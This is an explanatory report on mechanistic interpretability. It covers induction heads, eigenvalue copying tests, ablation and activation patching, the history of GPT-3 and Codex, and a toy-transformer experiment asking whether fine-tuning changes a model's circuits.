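# Do circuits found in toy transformers appear in large language models, and does fine-tuning change them?

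## What are circuits and toy models, and what were GPT-3 and Codex?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Almost all current ones are transformers, a network design from 2017. A large transformer contains billions of numerical weights, which are set during training and which no person can read directly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study these weights, and the numbers the network produces as it runs, to try to work out what the network computes. A circuit is a small set of a network's parts, with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable piece of behaviour, such as completing a phrase that has already occurred once. Researchers often start with toy models, which are transformers small or simplified enough for a person to follow their workings in full.

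GPT-3 and Codex are families of language models that OpenAI built in 2020 and 2021. GPT-3 was a general model. OpenAI made Codex by fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained model on new, usually narrower data, in this case computer code. Researchers who studied toy models guessed that Codex might work differently inside from GPT-3.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or runs of spaces. They come from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. For a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text.

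*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), published by the AI company Anthropic, gives a description of this process that much later work on circuits relies on. The description centres on the residual stream, a vector (a list of numbers) at each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, the list of numbers that stands for that token. Each layer reads the vector and adds its result to it. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector into logits. Because layers only add to the stream, what an early layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. Circuits that span several layers depend on earlier results staying available.

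A standard transformer alternates between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel, each copying information from earlier positions to the current one. An MLP layer processes each position separately through a bank of neurons, typically four for each dimension of the residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only transformers with at most two layers. They left out MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, because they had little success interpreting MLP neurons. They called this omission a major weakness of their work, and estimated that attention-only analysis can cover less than a third of a large model's parameters, since many of its attention heads also interact with MLP layers.

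A token's embedding can also go straight to the unembedding, bypassing every layer. The contribution of this direct path to the logits is the matrix product $W_U W_E$, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. The path uses no information from other positions, so at best it can store which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A model with no layers would consist only of a table of such pairs. In bigger models, the direct path tends to hold the pairs that general grammatical rules do not cover.

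### Where a head attends, and what it writes

An attention head does two separable jobs, and the separation is probably the most useful idea in the 2021 paper. In its notation, the output of a head is

$$h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\,x, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K\, x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at all positions, and $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's learned weight matrices. $A$ is a table of attention weights that gives, for each position, the share of its attention that goes to itself and to each earlier position. The symbol $\otimes$ means that $A$ mixes information across positions while $W_O W_V$ transforms the vector at each position.

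The QK circuit produces the attention pattern $A$. The head computes a query from the current position (using $W_Q$) and a key from every available position (using $W_K$), and the better a key matches the query, the more attention that position gets. The OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. Researchers can study the two circuits separately by running the model once, saving all the attention patterns, and running it again with those patterns frozen. In an attention-only model, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens.

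In a one-layer model, both circuits can be multiplied out into tables over the vocabulary. The tables are huge (an OV table for 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion entries), but each entry can be interpreted. Together they describe three-token patterns, such as "keep … in" followed by "mind". In this example, the QK circuit depends only on "keep" and "in", and the OV circuit only on "keep" and "mind". As a result, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors. Reading the weights can therefore explain a mistake that looks senseless from the outputs alone.

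### An induction head, step by step

The best-known circuit in the toy models consists of an induction head and the earlier head whose output it uses. After "Ada Lovelace met Ada", a reader would guess "Lovelace". Assuming for simplicity that each word is one token, a two-layer attention-only model can reach the same answer as follows.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. At "Lovelace" it attends to "Ada" and adds a copy of "Ada" to the residual stream there, in a different part of the vector from the one that holds "Lovelace". The position now carries both its own token and its predecessor.
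2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query at the final "Ada" from the current token. It forms its keys from the predecessors that the first head wrote. The key at "Lovelace" contains "Ada", so it matches, and the head attends to "Lovelace".
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token at that position. The logit of "Lovelace" goes up.

When the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and contributes almost nothing. A follow-up paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), defines the induction head by two properties, both visible here. The first is prefix matching, in which the head attends to the token that came after an earlier copy of the current one. The second is copying, in which the head raises the logit of the attended token.

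A one-layer model cannot do this, because the attention score between the final "Ada" and "Lovelace" depends only on those two tokens and their positions. The score cannot reflect that another "Ada" came just before "Lovelace", since no earlier layer has copied that information to the position of "Lovelace". Extra heads in the same layer would not help, because they all run at once and none can use another's output. A one-layer head can still copy "Lovelace" if that name often followed "Ada" in the training text, but it has no such statistics to use when the pair is new.

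Elhage and colleagues used this difference as a test, giving a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times so that knowing which words usually go together could not help. The induction heads still attended to the right places. The researchers call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the first head's output enters the second head's keys. This is the simplest way to build an induction head, though some models use more elaborate induction heads that match more than one preceding token.

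The 2021 paper also tests the weights, because attention patterns alone do not show that a head copies. Expressed in terms of the vocabulary, a head's OV circuit is the matrix $M = W_U W_O W_V W_E$, which gives the effect of each attended token on the logit of each possible next token. An eigenvector of $M$ is a combination of tokens $v$ that $M$ only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to that combination of tokens raises the logits of the same combination, which is roughly what copying means. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so mostly positive eigenvalues suggest that a head copies. In one of the one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads were copying heads by this measure, and inspecting the weights by hand gave the same result.

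The test is good evidence and falls short of proof. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the same total as its diagonal, and the diagonal of $M$ holds each token's effect on its own logit. Positive eigenvalues therefore guarantee copying on average, with room for exceptions. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet the first token lowers its own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases and treat the eigenvalues as a summary that has so far agreed with other checks.

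For induction heads, they applied the same measure to the OV circuit to test for copying, and to the part of the QK circuit that runs through the previous-token head to test for matching. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both. They had picked these heads for their strong K-composition, but that did not guarantee the result, because strong composition does not by itself imply positive eigenvalues. A bug affected one diagram in the paper. The corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens, but the role of the previous-token head did not change.

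### Ablation and activation patching

Reading weights in this way is much harder when a model has MLP layers and dozens of attention layers. For large models, researchers mostly intervene in a running network and observe how the output changes.

Ablation is the simpler intervention. It removes a component's output to test what the model loses without it. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with the component's average over a dataset. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) ablated the induction heads that copy individual tokens. The models then paraphrased text that they had copied verbatim when intact. Those heads were evidently necessary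 for exact repetition, but some other part of the network could still preserve the meaning.

Ablation does not show what a model uses a component for. To complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a model has to process English, identify a landmark and retrieve a location, and damage to any of these steps could make the answer wrong. Activation patching tests a narrower question by replacing a component's output with its output from a second, carefully chosen run. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites the output of one MLP layer with the saved one, and checks how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each layer shows where the model processes the identity of the landmark. Components that deal only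 with English grammar do the same thing in both runs, so swapping their outputs changes nothing.

Patching can also run the other way, from a clean prompt into a corrupted one, to find what restores the right answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the letters in a word, scores the result as a share:

$$R = \frac{m_p - m_0}{m_1 - m_0}$$

Here $m$ is a measure of performance, for instance the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The researcher computes it for the clean prompt ($m_1$), the corrupted prompt ($m_0$), and the corrupted prompt with the patch in place ($m_p$). For example, if $m$ is 4 on the Colosseum prompt, −4 on the Louvre prompt and 2 after patching, the patch has restored 6 of the 8 points lost, or 75%.

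Corrupting one component in a clean run tests whether the model needs it, while restoring one component in a corrupted run tests whether it is enough on its own to recover the behaviour. In an induction circuit, restoring the later head's output may recover the behaviour completely, because that output already contains the contribution of the earlier head, the previous-token head. A researcher who ran only this test could overlook the previous-token head. Corrupting the heads one at a time in a clean run would reveal both.

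Redundancy causes the opposite error. Some models have backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so an important head looked less than a third as important as it was. They also warn that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts used in the experiment. A claim to have found "the" circuit for a task may therefore be too broad.

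### GPT-3 and the first Codex

GPT-3 is an ordinary transformer at a very large scale. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight models of the same general design, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and calls only the largest one GPT-3. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 attention heads each, or 9,216 heads in total, compared with about a dozen in a toy model. Its residual stream has 12,288 dimensions.

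Each of the eight GPT-3 models trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the training mix came from Common Crawl, a large scrape of the web that OpenAI filtered for quality, and another 22% from a collection of linked web pages. Books and English Wikipedia supplied the rest. GPT-3 drew attention in 2020 for in-context learning. Given a few examples of a task in its prompt, it could often continue the task without any change to its weights. Induction heads are one proposed explanation for this ability.

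OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 specifically to program, but found that it could write simple programs from a description, which led to Codex. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT models on Python files from 54 million public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. They collected 179 gigabytes in May 2020 and kept 159 after filtering out, for example, code that was probably auto-generated. The resulting models have from 12 million to 12 billion parameters.

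The largest Codex model in the paper is about a fifteenth of the size of the full GPT-3, so a difference between the two could come from size as easily as from training on code. The fine-tuning was also heavy, running for 100 billion tokens, a third as many as GPT-3's whole pretraining, whereas fine-tuning often uses thousands of examples. Because indentation is so common in Python, Chen and colleagues also added tokens to the vocabulary for runs of spaces of different lengths, which cut the number of tokens needed to represent code by about 30%.

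OpenAI tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems it wrote for the purpose. Each problem gives the opening line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model's code counts as correct only if it passes a set of tests. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100 attempts. A GPT model of the same size without the code training solved none with one attempt. Size doesn't explain this difference, since smaller models trained on code also did better than the GPT model. With one attempt, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters whose training data included 8% GitHub code, solved 11.4%, and a Codex model with only 300 million parameters solved slightly more.

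The paper's most suggestive result for a question about circuits is that starting from GPT-3 gave Codex no improvement over training on code from scratch. Chen and colleagues had expected GPT-3's knowledge of language to help, and they write that it did not "possibly because the fine-tuning dataset is so large". Training did converge faster from GPT-3, so they kept that starting point.

Codex therefore didn't need any circuits it inherited to reach its final skill, since a model that started without them did just as well. Fine-tuning did not necessarily erase them, though, and Codex's faster convergence suggests that at least some were useful early in training. Performance figures can't be used to tell whether the two models compute their answers in the same way, because models that work differently can reach the same score. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) reports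 a different result for Code Llama, a code model that Meta made by fine-tuning its general model Llama 2. Its developers found that, for a given budget, fine-tuning beat training the same architecture on code alone. The two findings are compatible if a head start matters most when training stops early, but the models and data differ too much to be sure.

### What became of the original models

OpenAI now uses the name Codex for newer products. It launched a coding tool called Codex CLI on 16 April 2025 and a cloud-based agent called Codex a month later (Visual Studio Magazine, *The Return of Codex AI as an Agent*, 2025). An agent here is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by running commands and editing files. The cloud agent launched with codex-1, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. OpenAI trained codex-1 by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, which rewards working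 results instead of training the model to imitate existing code (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI has since changed the models that Codex runs on, and its *GPT-6.2* documentation covers using that model in Codex. The rest of this report uses "Codex" alone to mean the 2021 family of models, which is separate from all of these.

It is unclear exactly when the original models became unavailable. Outsiders used them through an API, a service that sends text to OpenAI's computers and returns the model's continuation. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page says all four Codex models on the API were shut down on 23 March 2023, three days after the announcement. According to an email to customers, which a user posted in the forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, this was because the newer GPT-3.5 models had become good at code. But the *Deprecations* page also lists a later shutdown date for one of the four, code-davinci-002,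 of 4 January 2024, the same day as the GPT-3 base models. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* says existing customers on its cloud could keep using code-davinci-002 until 5 July 2024. General access to Codex therefore ended in March 2023, but the last known copy open to customers remained available until mid-2024.

Even while the service ran, it was of little use for studying circuits. Ablation and patching require overwriting numbers in the middle of a computation, and the eigenvalue test requires the weights, but an API gives access to neither those numbers nor the weights. Outsiders also could not be certain what they were testing. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) evaluated code-davinci-001 through the API and notes that its training data were unknown, so the test files might have been among them.

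OpenAI never published the weights of any GPT-3 or Codex model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns to open source roots with new models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b* reports that the two open models OpenAI released in August 2025 were its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) observed that nobody could download Codex and run it. OpenAI's withdrawal of the model therefore ended all outside research on it.

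Outsiders therefore need substitutes, ideally a general model and a code model made from it, both with public weights, such as Llama 2 and Code Llama. Code Llama comes in four sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Like Codex, it was trained mostly on public code, and about 8% of its training data is ordinary language related to code. A researcher can find a circuit in Llama 2 and look for it in Code Llama. The pair matches OpenAI's models only loosely, because Llama 2 is a later model with different training data and Code Llama was trained on more than Python.

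## What specialised circuits did the tiny models learn?

The guess about Codex came from a small experiment on transformers with fewer than 10,000 parameters each. The person who ran it had taken up interpretability as a hobby about two months earlier and wanted to see how induction heads emerge when a model goes from one layer to two. The trained models copied earlier letters, as expected, but they also relied heavily on circuits that lowered the probability of letters that were unlikely to come next.

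### The task and the three models

Each training sequence has 24 letters and is a six-letter block written four times, such as ABCDEFABCDEFABCDEFABCDEF. The experimenter drew the blocks at random from all $26^6$ (about 309 million) possibilities, so a letter can occur more than once in a block. Training ran for 10,000 steps of 256 sequences, so it covered at most 2.56 million different sequences, less than 1% of the total. Memorising them would have helped a model this small very little.

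The first six letters are random and so unpredictable, but they determine the other 18. An induction head would predict nearly all of those 18 correctly when the letters in the block are all different. It would miss only the first letter of the second block, because the letter before it has appeared only once so far.

A model can also solve the task by an easier method. The block length never changes, so the next letter is always the same as the letter five places before the current one. A head that attends a fixed distance back can find it without matching letters, so the task is a weak test of whether a model will learn induction.

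All the models were attention-only, with four heads in each layer and a residual stream of 32 dimensions. They had no biases (constant terms added to a layer's result) and no layer normalisation, which standard transformers use to rescale the residual stream before it enters each layer. The embedding and unembedding have 26 × 32 = 832 weights each, and each attention layer has four 32 × 32 matrices, so a one-layer model has 5,760 weights and a two-layer model has 9,856. Information about position enters only the queries and keys, so the residual stream initially contains only the identity of the letter.

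The experiment compared a one-layer model, a two-layer model, and a one-layer model with "smeared keys". Smeared keys are a change to the attention layer that makes induction possible in a single layer. Smearing does the job of the previous-token head by mixing each key with the one before it:

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $k_j$ is the ordinary key at position $j$, and $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. When $s$ is close to 0, the key at B mostly contains information about the A before it, so a head can attend directly to B as the letter after A.

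### What the eigenvalues showed

To find out whether a part of the network copies or suppresses, the experimenter used the eigenvalue test described above and reduced it to one number:

$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix that takes letters to logits. The score is 1 if all are positive, which suggests copying, and −1 if all are negative, which suggests suppression.

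The direct path scored very close to −1 in all three models, meaning that after an A, it lowers the logit of another A. In the one-layer model with smeared keys, two of the four heads also scored fairly close to −1 and attended to the last few letters. The experimenter called them anti-induction heads. All four heads in the first layer of the two-layer model did something similar.

The score measures the direction of an effect but not its size. Dividing every entry of the matrix by 100 leaves the score unchanged, although the suppression almost disappears. Another advantage of the direct path over the heads is that its 32 dimensions are enough for a separate rule for each of the 26 letters. If the four heads divide those dimensions equally, as is usual, each has only eight, so at most eight of its 26 eigenvalues can be nonzero. A single head can therefore suppress letters in general but can't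 adjust each one independently.

### Why suppression pays

The direct path must single out the current letter because of what the rest of the model is doing. All 26 letters are equally likely to come next, so a model with only a direct path would do best to treat them alike. The experimenter's explanation was that a letter follows itself only one time in 26, but every other letter also follows it one time in 26.

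Suppose the heads find the block's six letters and copy them all equally, without predicting which comes next. Each letter, including the current one, gets a probability of about 1/6. The current letter's true chance of coming next is still 1/26, so copying makes it more than four times too likely. The direct path can correct this side effect by suppressing the current letter. Lowering its logit by $\ln 5$, or about 1.61, changes its odds from 1:5 to 1:25, which is a probability of 1/26.

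The standard measure of how well a model predicts is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct letter. Its unit is the nat. A confident correct prediction costs close to 0 nats, and a uniform guess among 26 letters costs $\ln 26$, or 3.26. Since no model can do better than a uniform guess on the first six letters, the lowest possible average loss over the 24 letters is

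$$\frac{6 \ln 26 + 18 \times 0}{24} \approx 0.81$$

If scoring starts at the second letter, because nothing comes before the first, the minimum is 0.71.

A model can reach this minimum by suppression alone if the six letters are all different. Once the block is known, none of the five most recent letters can come next, so ruling them out leaves only the right one. The table below gives the average loss for a model that rules out some of the most recent letters and guesses evenly among the rest of the block.

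| Recent letters ruled out | Letters left | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.02 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.81 |

Each further letter ruled out is worth more than the last, which gives training a steady reason to extend the suppression backwards.

On random test sequences, the one-layer model with smeared keys had a loss of 1.24 and the two-layer model had a loss of 1.40. The table's value for four letters falls between these losses, but this does not show that the models rule out exactly four. Partial copying combined with partial suppression could produce the same loss. The table also ignores repeated letters, which occur in about 46% of random blocks.

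Both models have losses well above the minimum. If the loss on each of the first six letters is 3.26 nats, the average loss on the remaining 18 is about 0.57 nats in the one-layer model and 0.78 in the two-layer model. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57% and 46% for letters that a perfect model would predict with certainty. The two-layer model did worse than the one-layer model, even though its second layer makes ordinary induction possible.

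Some of the suppression may result from the training settings rather than the task. The experimenter used a weight decay of 1.0, ten times GPT-3's setting. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero during training, and small weights make it hard for a head to concentrate its attention on one position. A model whose heads can't do this will copy several letters at once, which makes suppression more useful. This explanation is untested because the experimenter did not vary the weight decay.

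### The three algorithms in words

The experimenter summed up each model as a short procedure. The plain one-layer model does the crude copying described above, with a simple correction. Its heads copy roughly the last ten letters, giving more weight to recent ones, and its direct path makes an immediate repeat less likely.

The one-layer model with smeared keys is more precise. Two heads copy the letter five places back. The other two heads and the direct path rule out about three recent letters, including the current one. After ABCDEFAB, for example, the first two heads promote C, while the other components suppress B, A and F. The experimenter had added smeared keys so that a single layer could match letters, but the copying heads seem to rely on distance instead, which was apparently sufficient.

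The two-layer model is the hardest to describe, and the experimenter was less confident about it. The direct path and the first-layer heads rule out about the last three letters at every position. Second-layer heads then copy these results from the last three positions or so, which rules out letters further back. After ABCDEFAB, the first layer has ruled out B, A and F at the current position. One position earlier it ruled out A, F and E, and one before that F, E and D. Together, these rule out B, A, F, E and D, leaving C, the right answer.

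Suppressing one more letter would rule out C as well, and the experimenter could only estimate that the suppression reaches four to six letters. The second layer also promotes the right letter by copying it from where it first occurred in the sequence. To find that place, the second-layer heads use the output of one first-layer head through K-composition, the same kind of link that connects the two heads of an induction circuit.

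The experimenter guessed that anti-induction heads appear because the model has four heads for only six candidate letters, so ruling out wrong letters helps noticeably. The arithmetic supports this guess. Ruling out one wrong letter from $n$ equally likely letters lowers the loss by $\ln\frac{n}{n-1}$, which is 0.18 nats for six letters and 0.001 for a thousand. The argument is weaker for real text, where the candidates are far from equally likely. If copying makes one token much too probable, suppressing that token can help even when the vocabulary is large, and researchers have since found heads that suppress earlier tokens in much larger models.

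### A failure found by reading the weights

If the models suppress immediate repeats, they should do badly on sequences of doubled letters. After seeing this suppression in the weights, the experimenter tested sequences built from blocks such as AABBCC. The loss rose to 2.31 in both the one-layer model with smeared keys and the two-layer model, increases of 86% and 65% respectively. The plain one-layer model also did much worse than usual.

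These are valid training sequences, so the models failed on the kind of data they were trained for. Only one block in 17,576 has this form, so each model's training would have included about 150 of them. A single doubled letter is much more common. About a fifth of all sequences contain at least one, counting the join between one block and the next. Training therefore penalised the suppression regularly, but the suppression helped more at other positions than it hurt at doubled letters.

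The result also shows that the models discourage repeated letters without forbidding them, so the experimenter's statement that the direct path "prevents" a letter from occurring twice in a row is too strong. If it did, the model would give almost no probability to half of the letters in AABBCC, and the loss would be very high. The actual loss is 2.31, which is still better than the 3.26 of a uniform guess.

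This is still the best evidence in the experiment that reading the weights was informative, because the experimenter used them to make a specific prediction that turned out to be right. The average test loss did not reveal the problem, and a random test set would contain too few such sequences for anyone to notice it.

### Two models that continue the same string differently

The experimenter tested a second prediction on sequences unlike any in training. Each started with 12 letters made of two different blocks, such as XYZRSTABCDEF. In training the second block always repeats the first, so these sequences have no correct continuation. Based on the algorithms above, the experimenter expected the two-layer model to repeat the first block (XYZRSTXYZRST) and the one-layer model with smeared keys to repeat the second (ABCDEFABCDEF). The experimenter ran the models on many such strings and measured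 the loss on the last 12 letters for each continuation.

| Continuation | One layer, smeared keys | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| XYZRSTXYZRST (first block) | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| ABCDEFABCDEF (recent block) | 0.73 | 6.42 |

Each model predicts the continuation the experimenter expected better than the other one, but the margin varies greatly between models. The two-layer model predicts a return to the first block about as well as it predicts ordinary sequences, as if the second block were not there. On the other continuation, its loss is almost twice that of a uniform guess, so it is confidently wrong.

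Judging by that loss of 6.42, the circuit evidently does not carry out the general induction algorithm, although it uses K-composition. The experimenter did not draw this conclusion. A general induction head would handle ABCDEFABCDEF easily. Once A has appeared for the second time, the earlier AB points to B, the earlier BC points to C, and so on for 11 of the 12 letters. By the last few letters, the recent text also looks exactly like an ordinary training sequence, so the model must be misled by the first block, which is now far back and irrelevant, and not by suppression of recent letters. The second-layer heads probably find their target at least partly by its position near the start, which always worked in training.

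The one-layer model is less clear-cut. If it only copied the letter five places back, it would predict ABCDEF after the first 12 letters and get the first half of the XYZRST continuation badly wrong. Its loss of 0.99 is too low for that. It favours the recent block but still gives the other a good deal of probability, so the description "copy the letter five places back" must be incomplete.

Such gaps are common when researchers replace a network with a simpler account of it. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) examines transformers trained on tasks that include balanced brackets and code completion. The researchers simplified the models with methods such as clustering, and found that the simplified versions matched the originals more closely on data like the training data than on data that required the model to generalise. A simplified version sometimes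 failed where the original generalised, and sometimes did better than the original. An algorithm described in words simplifies the model even more drastically, so it needs testing on unfamiliar input, as the experimenter did with the two-block strings.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that a model's attention patterns on familiar data can predict how it will behave on unfamiliar data. Models whose patterns reflected a hierarchical rule were likely to apply such a rule to new data, even when ablation showed that they did not rely on those patterns to carry it out. Attention patterns can therefore indicate which rule a model has learned without being the mechanism that implements it.

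The same could be true of the tiny models. The experimenter's evidence consists of attention patterns, eigenvalues and the two successful predictions, but the experimenter did not ablate anything. For the two-layer model, the obvious test would be to ablate the first-layer head that supposedly guides the second layer and see whether the model still returns to the first block.

### From the tiny models to Codex

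The experimenter guessed from these results that fine-tuning might make a model such as Codex work differently inside from a general one such as GPT-3. The experimenter also guessed that models might learn specialised circuits they do not strictly need, which could make interpretability much harder, but warned that both guesses were "only slightly better than a random guess".

The first guess is based on the idea that training on narrow data favours circuits that fit its particular statistics, even when a more general circuit would also work. The tiny models are a fair example. Induction would have solved most of the task, and a model trained on ordinary text has induction heads, but these models learned suppression and copying by position instead. Their results also confirm that two models can have similar test losses and still compute their answers differently.

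The biggest difficulty is that the experiment involved no fine-tuning. The tiny models started from random weights, so they had no general circuits to keep or lose, whereas Codex started from GPT-3's weights. If a model already has a working induction circuit, it may keep using that circuit during training because a replacement would bring little improvement. This objection is weaker for Codex than for most fine-tuned models, because Codex was fine-tuned for so long that it ended up no better than a model trained on code from scratch. The comparison with training from scratch is much weaker for a model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples.

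A closer experiment would take little compute. One could train a small transformer on repeated blocks of many different lengths, so that counting positions fails and the model has to match letters. One could then fine-tune it on six-letter blocks only and check whether the induction heads keep working, go unused or turn into something else.

The data are also a poor match for code. A model can succeed on fixed-length blocks by counting. In a Python file, a variable name can recur after five tokens or five hundred, so predicting it benefits from general matching, which the toy task doesn't require. Python files also contain comments and documentation in English, so some of a general model's circuits would be useful even to a model trained only on code.

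The tiny models differ from large language models in more than parameter count. They have 32 dimensions for only 26 letters, so the direct path can hold an independent rule for every pair of letters. GPT-3 has about four times as many tokens as dimensions, so its direct path has to share rules between tokens. The tiny models also have no MLP layers, so they can't show whether fine-tuning on code mostly changes those layers. The reported results cover only one trained model of each design, and another two-layer model started from different random weights might have learned ordinary induction.

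The evidence is mixed on the second guess, that needless circuits make interpretability harder. One hobbyist described all three models in a few lines and predicted two of their weaknesses, so specialised circuits were no great obstacle at this size. But the two-layer model suppresses recent letters in the direct path, the first layer and the second layer. This overlap can make ablation misleading, as backup heads do. The same redundancy would be much harder to work out in a model with thousands of heads.

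## What would count as the same circuit in two models?

To check whether Code Llama still uses a circuit from Llama 2, a researcher first has to decide what "the same circuit" means. People use the phrase in three senses: the same behaviour (both models give the same answers on a task), the same algorithm (they reach those answers by the same steps), or the same components in the same places (for example, head 5 of layer 6 is an induction head in both).

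### One task, two algorithms

A task in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) shows how the three senses differ. The model receives a list of $n$ numbers between 1 and $n$ and must decide whether each number occurs exactly once. For $n = 3$, the answer is yes for 3, 1, 2 and no for 1, 2, 2. A model can sort the list and check that the result is 1, 2, ..., $n$. It can also look for duplicates by counting, since a list of $n$ numbers with no duplicates must contain every number from 1 to $n$. Both methods are always right, so we can't tell from a model's outputs which one it uses.

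Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for lists of ten numbers, four that sort and two that count, directly into the weights of transformers. They generated 100 variants of each, changing the architecture and weights but keeping the procedure. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate. Two variants of one sorting model share a behaviour and an algorithm but not their components, while a sorting model and a counting model share only the behaviour.

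Whether two models use the same algorithm depends on how finely we describe what they do. Some of the sorting models sort in ascending order and others in descending order, and we could reasonably call that one algorithm or two.

Comparing heads by their position within a layer means little for models trained separately, because the numbering is arbitrary. Swapping two heads in a layer, together with all their weights, doesn't change what the model computes. In a fine-tuned model, each head starts with the weights of the corresponding head in the base model, so it makes sense to ask whether head 5 of layer 6 does the same job in Llama 2 and in a Code Llama model of the same size. Fine-tuning can change what that head does even if both models need it.

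### Scoring heads by their attention

The cheapest test gives every head in both models a score for some defined behaviour. For a previous-token head, the score can be the average attention that each token pays to the one before it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{a_2 + a_3 + \dots + a_n}{n-1}$$

Here $a_i$ is the share of the head's attention that goes from token $i$ to the token just before it, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence. The sum starts at the second token because nothing comes before the first. A head that attends only to the preceding token scores 1.

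Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, applied this score to Pythia, a family of open models, at four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. For each size, Trott used nine copies that Pythia's developers had trained from different random starting weights, known as seeds. Nearly all of them developed strong previous-token attention after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, but its location varied much more than its timing. In the smallest models, the heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others.

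The study illustrates a broader proposal, which names five axes along which a finding about one model might hold for another:

- Functional: components in both models meet the same definition of what they do.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Positional: they sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Relational: they connect to the same kinds of component, as an induction head does to a previous-token head.
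- Configurational: they correspond to similar regions or structures in the space of weights.

Trott grants that function is probably the only strictly necessary axis, but argues that agreement on the others makes the identification more convincing. Trott also considers the objection that automated tools could search every new model from scratch, and replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary for comparing the results. Trott defends using previous-token heads, despite the complaint that they are too simple, on the grounds that generalisation ought to work at least for them. This is a fair defence of the framework, but it gives little reason to expect the same regularity from complicated circuits. Trott also measured only attention, so the functional axis remains untested even for these heads.

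The developmental axis adds almost nothing to a comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version, because the two share the same training history until fine-tuning begins. Position is more informative, because a circuit that has moved must have changed.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared attention patterns across models without choosing a behaviour in advance. They trained many copies of small GPT-style models, recorded each head's attention patterns on a fixed set of prompts, and looked for the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in layer 5. When the search covered all layers, most heads' best matches were still at a similar depth, but the middle layers were again the least consistent. In the deeper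 layers, the unstable heads tended to be more important to the model than their neighbours.

The content of the residual stream varied much less between copies than the heads did, so different sets of heads can apparently produce similar intermediate results. Heads with similar attention scores could also produce different results, because an attention score measures only the QK circuit and not what a head writes to the residual stream.

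### Overlap and faithfulness

Once a researcher has found a circuit in each model, the simplest comparison is to count what they share. The usual measure is the Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one circuit has six heads, the other has eight, and they share four, there are ten different heads in total and the overlap is 4/10, or 0.4. The same formula works for edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. Edge overlap is a stricter test, since two circuits can contain the same heads and connect them differently.

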